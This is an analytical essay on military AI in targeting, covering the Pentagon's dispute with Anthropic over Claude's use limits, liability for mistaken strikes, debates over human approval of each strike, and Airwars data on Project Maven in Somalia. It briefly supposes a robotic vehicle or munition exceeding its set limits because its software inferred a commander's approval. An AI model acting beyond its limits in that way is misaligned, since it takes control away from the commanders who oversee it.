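The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably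 feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon's case is partly about democratic authority. Voters can remove a government and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a software company's management. The case is also about reliability, because a commander cannot plan around a tool whose maker may decide mid-operation that a lawful task breaches its terms. The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company having the power to enforce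 those limits.

Anthropic's case rests on what a supplier knows about its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. A manufacturer that knows its product fails in some use has good reason not to sell it for that use. Requiring only that uses be "lawful" also sets a low bar, because American law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can amend Directive 3000.09 by itself.

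OpenAI announced its contract with the Pentagon as the dispute with Anthropic came to a head. By OpenAI's account, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The part of this limit that rests on policy will loosen if the Pentagon relaxes that policy, even though the limit sounds close to what Anthropic asked for.

Anthropic has the better argument about reliability, and the Pentagon has the better one about who should make rules for the armed forces in the long run. Neither argument settles whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing its terms. A customer whose terms are refused can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did within months. That quick replacement also shows how little one supplier's limits can achieve, since they bind only that supplier's model, while a law would bind every supplier and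 the Pentagon.

The dispute also has less to do with targeting than the publicity suggested. Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned decision support, so the contract left the same gap as the directive. The company's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not prevent Claude's use in Maven during the Iran campaign.

### Who answers for a reasonable mistake?

Suppose the strike killed the driver, and the tubes on the truck were irrigation pipe. The detector had passed its tests. The analyst confirmed a label that fitted the picture, the lawyer relied on the analyst, the commander had a second report that later proved to be a copy of the first, and the crew saw nobody else nearby. Each person did roughly what a competent colleague would have done.

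The people in the chain will probably not be criminally liable for a strike that hits civilians by mistake. The war crime of attacking civilians requires that a person meant to attack civilians or, on a broader view that some courts have taken, was reckless about whether they were civilians. An honest mistake about the facts usually rules out that intent. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but only if the subordinates committed crimes.

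The closest precedent is the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also advised against assigning criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The same reasoning would excuse almost everyone who works from a shared record. The CIA did, however, dismiss one officer and reprimand six others.

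Suing the manufacturer has not worked well either. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. Courts have good reasons not to retry battles, but the ruling leaves makers of targeting software at little risk of being held liable to the families of people their errors help to kill.

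Responsibility is easier to assign to the state than to an individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it, even if no individual has been found guilty. But the duty to verify targets covers only what is feasible. If everyone took all feasible steps, the state may not have broken the rule, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake is still a violation. Governments sometimes pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

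Militaries can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. American service members can be punished for neglecting a duty, but only if they had that duty. After US forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members and charged none with a crime. Such penalties tend to fall on the people nearest the strike. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

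The analyst, who had one picture and a few minutes, acted reasonably. The same may not be true of whoever let copied reports count as separate sightings, set the number of nominations per shift, or accepted the detector's error rate for a farming district. They had weeks to make those decisions, which determined how many misidentified trucks would get through review. In most forces, nobody has to sign for such decisions. If a named official did, an investigator could ask whether that official acted reasonably, and not only whether the person who gave final approval did.

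## Is a human decision at each strike the right safeguard?

Most proposals for controlling military AI have a person approve each strike, but some people who want tighter control doubt that this is enough. Oliverio reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including staff from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment.

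A week earlier, Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, had raised a similar doubt but drawn the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who try to keep up with machine-speed warfare will have at best an illusion of control, and that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without human involvement are probably inevitable.

Much of the dispute depends on practical questions: whether a force can make its judgments about civilians in advance, whether a person deciding in a hurry improves accuracy, and whether a force facing a faster enemy can still have a human decide each strike.

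### Why a person should judge each attack

The legal argument rests mainly on proportionality. No formula can determine whether destroying one rocket launcher justifies killing three people in a farmhouse. The launcher's value depends on what it could do at the time, so the people who plan and decide on the attack have to weigh it then. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that US federal law does not clearly require real human control when an AI-enabled weapon kills someone.

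The argument from dignity would apply even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and carry the burden of that decision. On this view, an attack wrongs its victim if no human considered whether to kill them, even if they were a lawful target. Human judgment also leaves room for mercy. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collects soldiers' accounts of choosing not to shoot an enemy in their sights, in one case because the man was taking a bath. The law allowed these soldiers to fire, and software that attacks every lawful target would have done so.

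Artillery crews have fired at map coordinates for more than a century without considering the individuals there, so if the dignity argument is right, either much of ordinary warfare is wrong or it is enough for somebody to have considered the attack as a whole. A soldier who can see a man in a bath is also more likely to show mercy than an officer working through a list of names.

The argument from responsibility is that somebody must be able to answer for the choice of target. That requires human judgment to be a real part of the explanation for the choice, as Davidovic argues about AI agents. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a nomination does not provide the judgment that any of these arguments requires. The arguments support having a person judge every attack, which is more demanding than approving it, and they imply that a force should strike fewer targets if it cannot judge them all.

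### Can a force decide in advance?

Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that people control such systems mainly when they design them. In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. The colour means little by itself, so they look at how the van moves, the time of day and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, which will not get tired or frightened.

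That leaves a trade-off between missing a threat and killing civilians, which Santoro wants commanders to settle beforehand as a matter of policy. If a force considers a wrongful strike *k* times as bad as a missed launcher, it should fire only when the probability that the target is valid exceeds

*k* / (*k* + 1).

The threshold is 90% when *k* is 9 and 99% when *k* is 99. Without a common rule, one officer might fire at 70% and another might hold back at 95%.

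This is a good reason to set the threshold in advance but a weaker reason to let software apply it. When the software reports 90% confidence, it has to be right 90% of the time, even in snow or on unfamiliar ground. The right value of *k* also changes if a family walks out of the farmhouse. No threshold would have protected the school in Minab if the record included no uncertainty about the building.

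Critics object that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro replies that if a scene is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, one operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. That may be true of classifying the van, but the operator only has to notice something odd, such as ribbons on the bonnet and a line of decorated cars behind it, and hold fire. People can do this even if nobody included weddings among the cues.

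Under Santoro's plan, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of reviewing individual strikes. This would help with recurring errors, but slowly. Suppose that wrongful strikes rise from 1% of the total to 3%, and that monitors raise an alarm when they count seven in 300. They would have about an 80% chance of noticing the rise within 300 strikes, but about nine of those strikes would have hit the wrong target. They would also have to learn promptly which strikes were wrong, and battle damage assessment often fails to establish this. Monitoring would also miss an isolated error, such as a single outdated label, because it forms no pattern.

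*Meaningful Human Command* also proposes moving control to an earlier stage, by extending the existing military practice of mission command to machines. In mission command, a commander gives subordinates a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and they decide how to carry out the mission. The paper contrasts this with meaningful human control, which usually has four elements: trained and informed operators, a working way to intervene and enough time to do so, predictable and tested systems, and clear accountability. Its main objection is that control requiring constant intervention sacrifices the benefits of autonomy and fails when the enemy cuts the communications link.

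The paper's example shows why this is hard to apply to strikes. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a robotic vehicle and orders it to report any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle can't get a message through to the commander, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves it afterwards. That is sensible for an ambulance. But if a munition exceeded its limits because its software inferred that the commander would agree, somebody could be dead before the commander read the message. In a strike, the limits have to hold even when the link fails. A court martial also cannot try a vehicle for ignoring a limit, as it could a lieutenant.

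Moving decisions to an earlier stage does not protect them from wartime pressure. The Israeli army, for example, reportedly got more targets from its Lavender AI system by lowering the system's threshold for marking people. But early decisions are easier to trace to a person. Santoro would extend the military's distinction between mistake, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to the people who design, buy, test and deploy these systems. An engineer who ignored a known fault could then be held responsible.

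### What a hurried person adds

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a "false sense of security". Kahn's clearest example is the F/A-18 jet. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the pilot watches and remains responsible but must keep both hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

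The analogy only partly applies to strikes. Catapult launches are much alike, nobody is trying to deceive the computer, and a failure is obvious within seconds, so engineers can test the system thoroughly. Defending against a salvo of ballistic missiles with a Patriot battery is fairly similar, but searching for launchers among farm trucks is not.

A case from Syria gives the critics better support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, describes the US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019. That night, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military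 rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

In that case the software found a vehicle, as its developers intended, and a person decided to attack it. If Barakat's account is right, neither the software nor the commander identified who was inside. A raid was taking place 300 metres away, so the commander probably had little time to find out.

Approval under pressure adds little when the reviewer has only the information the machine has. Santoro argues against relying on an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and the experiments with reviewers support the same conclusion. But a force can give the reviewer independent evidence, and Santoro's argument then loses most of its strength.

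Software may also affect how much reviewers care about the people on the screen. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human when they believed an algorithm had selected them. Hiring is very different from targeting, and *Black Box Warfare* found that Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from software. If the effect does occur in targeting, it would strengthen the case for showing reviewers the scene itself instead of a score.

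### Does a faster enemy force the choice?

Hill and Gerras compare targeting staff to workers on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. Sensors and autonomous systems call for more decisions than people can make, so a queue forms, and nobody can slow the belt. If software sends 60 nominations an hour to a reviewer who can check 20, after three hours 120 are waiting, and the last of them will wait another six hours.

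The professors expect staff to improvise. Some will approve target nominations in bundles, supervising the system rather than deciding on each strike. Others will accept whatever the software recommends. Some will change its settings without permission, for example to show less detail or let the machine decide more cases. Each workaround clears one officer's queue but creates a less visible problem elsewhere. If the professors are right, requiring human approval could make the system slower and less safe than one designed to run without people.

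An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief argues that having a person make each decision limits the whole cycle to human speed, and that an enemy may not accept that limit. The essay makes this case first for cyber defence, where the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first observed attack fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. It is more cautious about lethal force. It argues that if reviewers can't really check the machine's work, a military should slow the system down or narrow its tasks until they can, or else admit that the decisions are autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

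How much a review slows a strike depends on how long the other steps take. A drone flying at 30 metres per second needs about five and a half minutes to reach a truck ten kilometres away. A one-minute review before launch adds 18% to that time. A review during the flight adds no time, provided the link works and the crew can still abort. For planned targets, a minute is negligible in a 72-hour air tasking cycle. The argument that human review is too slow is strongest for air defence, fights between drones, and places where jamming cuts the link. Those cases are important and probably becoming more common, but the strike on the school in Minab was not one of them.

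Striking false targets quickly is also a military disadvantage, because it wastes missiles. Neither essay gives an example of a side that lost a battle because people had to approve its strikes, so the claim that this would happen in a war with China is a forecast, though it may be right.

The forecast could become self-fulfilling. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that the United States is speeding up its own adoption of autonomous weapons, and Chinese planners can cite that just as American planners cite China. The pressure that Hill and Gerras describe would also remain without the reviewer, because whoever sets the software's limits would still have a commander who wants more targets.

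### Keeping AI out of target selection

A fourth group would refuse the technology altogether. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, from June 2026, calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain, including language models, remote biometric surveillance and software that generates targets. Its signatories say no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm.

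The best argument for banning software that proposes targets is about volume. When people prepared every target by hand, the shortage of analysts limited how many targets a force could propose. That shortage worked as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one, and review procedures developed around it. Software removes the limit immediately, while reviewers, lawyers and civilian-harm specialists remain as scarce as before, or become scarcer. A ban also would not depend on tired officers resisting pressure every day.

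A total ban would also remove useful tools, such as software that compares old and new images. It would not prevent every targeting mistake, because staff can pick the wrong building without AI, as they did in Belgrade in 1999. ARI, which is critical of autonomous weapons, accepts there is a serious case for AI in data processing, targeting and decision support.

The case for a narrower ban is stronger. A force could let software look for launchers and ships but bar it from nominating people because they behave like known militants, as Lavender reportedly did. A second picture can often show whether a tube is a rocket, but no picture shows whether someone belongs to an armed group, and a force seldom gets confirmed cases of membership from which a model could learn. Such a ban would slow targeting somewhat against insurgents but very little in a war between conventional armies.

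### Somalia before and after Maven

All four positions make claims about which arrangement harms fewer civilians, but few wars offer any data on this. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to find some in Somalia. According to Shabibi, who cites Manson's book, Maven reached the country's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars had already been recording alleged US strikes in Somalia for years, so the two years before Maven arrived could be compared with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

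| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are explained by the higher number of strikes, and about 19 by the higher death rate per strike.

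The rise in the share of harmful strikes is weaker evidence than it looks. If the underlying counts were about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

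Trump signed the declaration in March 2017, and Maven arrived in December. Airwars could compare the months between, when the looser rules applied without Maven, with the months after. That period may contain too few strikes for a firm answer, but the comparison would separate the effect of Maven from that of the looser rules better than comparing all strikes before December with all strikes after.

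The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved Maven. The software was also poor. First-generation models were sometimes less than 10% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, though that figure is not specific to Somalia, and the developers had trained the first models on Somali footage. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026, Intercept version) concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion but do not show that Maven increased harm. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians but gave no figures.

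### Does precision protect civilians?

The best evidence that technology can spare civilians comes from guided weapons. Suppose half of a weapon's shots land within *c* metres of the aimpoint, and the misses scatter evenly around it in a bell curve. The chance that one shot lands within *r* metres is then

1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²).

If a bomb must land within 20 metres of a truck, an unguided bomb with *c* at 100 metres has about a 3% chance of doing so. A force would need about 83 of these bombs for a 90% chance of success, and most of them would fall elsewhere around the farm. With *c* at 5 metres, one bomb is enough to reach that 90% chance.

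Kahn sees AI as the next step in this development, which runs from the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War through laser and GPS guidance to software that recognises targets. But unlike guidance, which makes bombs land more accurately, software that nominates targets affects which places a force bombs. The missile that hit the school in Minab seems to have landed where it was aimed.

Better sensors do not guarantee better results either. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, compared strikes in Afghanistan using classified military data for 2010 and 2011. He found that drone strikes were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, even though a drone crew can often watch a target for hours. He recommended better training for drone crews in avoiding civilian harm. Rules can also reduce civilian harm without new technology. In July 2009 the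 commander of international forces in Afghanistan restricted air strikes on homes, and the UN counted 596 civilian deaths caused by Afghan government and international forces that year, down from 828 in 2008. The restrictions covered only half the year, so they may not explain the whole decline.

The favourable evidence for AI concerns single steps, such as Maven detecting the shepherd faster than an analyst had. Such detections could save lives if somebody acts on them. There is no comparable evidence for a whole campaign. According to Airwars, a US official publicly linked particular strikes to Maven for the first time in February 2024. Local reports said those strikes killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Without a comparison to similar strikes that did not use Maven, nobody can tell whether that toll was higher or lower than usual.

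Less harm per strike may not reduce total harm if a force strikes more often. US forces in Somalia carried out 2.4 times as many strikes after Maven's arrival, so harm per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total harm the same. Supporters of AI usually cite harm per strike, while critics usually cite total harm. An honest evaluation would report both, along with the attacks that the extra strikes prevented.

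### A comparison that could settle it

A useful study would compare strikes that differ mainly in whether AI proposed the target, with similar targets and weapons and the same rules. Units rarely all receive new software on the same day, so researchers could compare those that have it with those still waiting. The investigators counting the dead would not know which strikes had used AI. The study would need about 200 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20% to 10%, and about 900 to detect a fall from 20% to 15%. Airwars had groups of 64 and 153 strikes in Somalia, but US forces struck many thousands of targets in Iran.

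Such a study would test AI nominations but not the value of human approval. To test that value, independent analysts could investigate a random sample of the nominations that officers refused and another of those they approved. If the refused nominations were wrong no more often than the approved ones, the officers were adding delay but no accuracy. If they were wrong much more often, the argument that approval is only an illusion would be false for that force. A military could do this with its own records while still reviewing every strike.

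Official casualty counts alone would not be enough. In Somalia, they would show almost no civilian deaths either before or after Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and commando raids there over more than a decade. The command's internal documents listed seven allegations from the first half of 2019 alone, involving at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while the military has confirmed five deaths.

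Outside counts of civilian deaths are imperfect too, because local reports can be wrong and strikes in remote areas may go unreported, but they can lead to official corrections. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that acknowledged those deaths in Yemen. Airwars had already documented the bombing campaign there strike by strike.

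In 2025, Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for US air strikes in Somalia. US forces carried out at least 104 air strikes there between January and the end of November 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).
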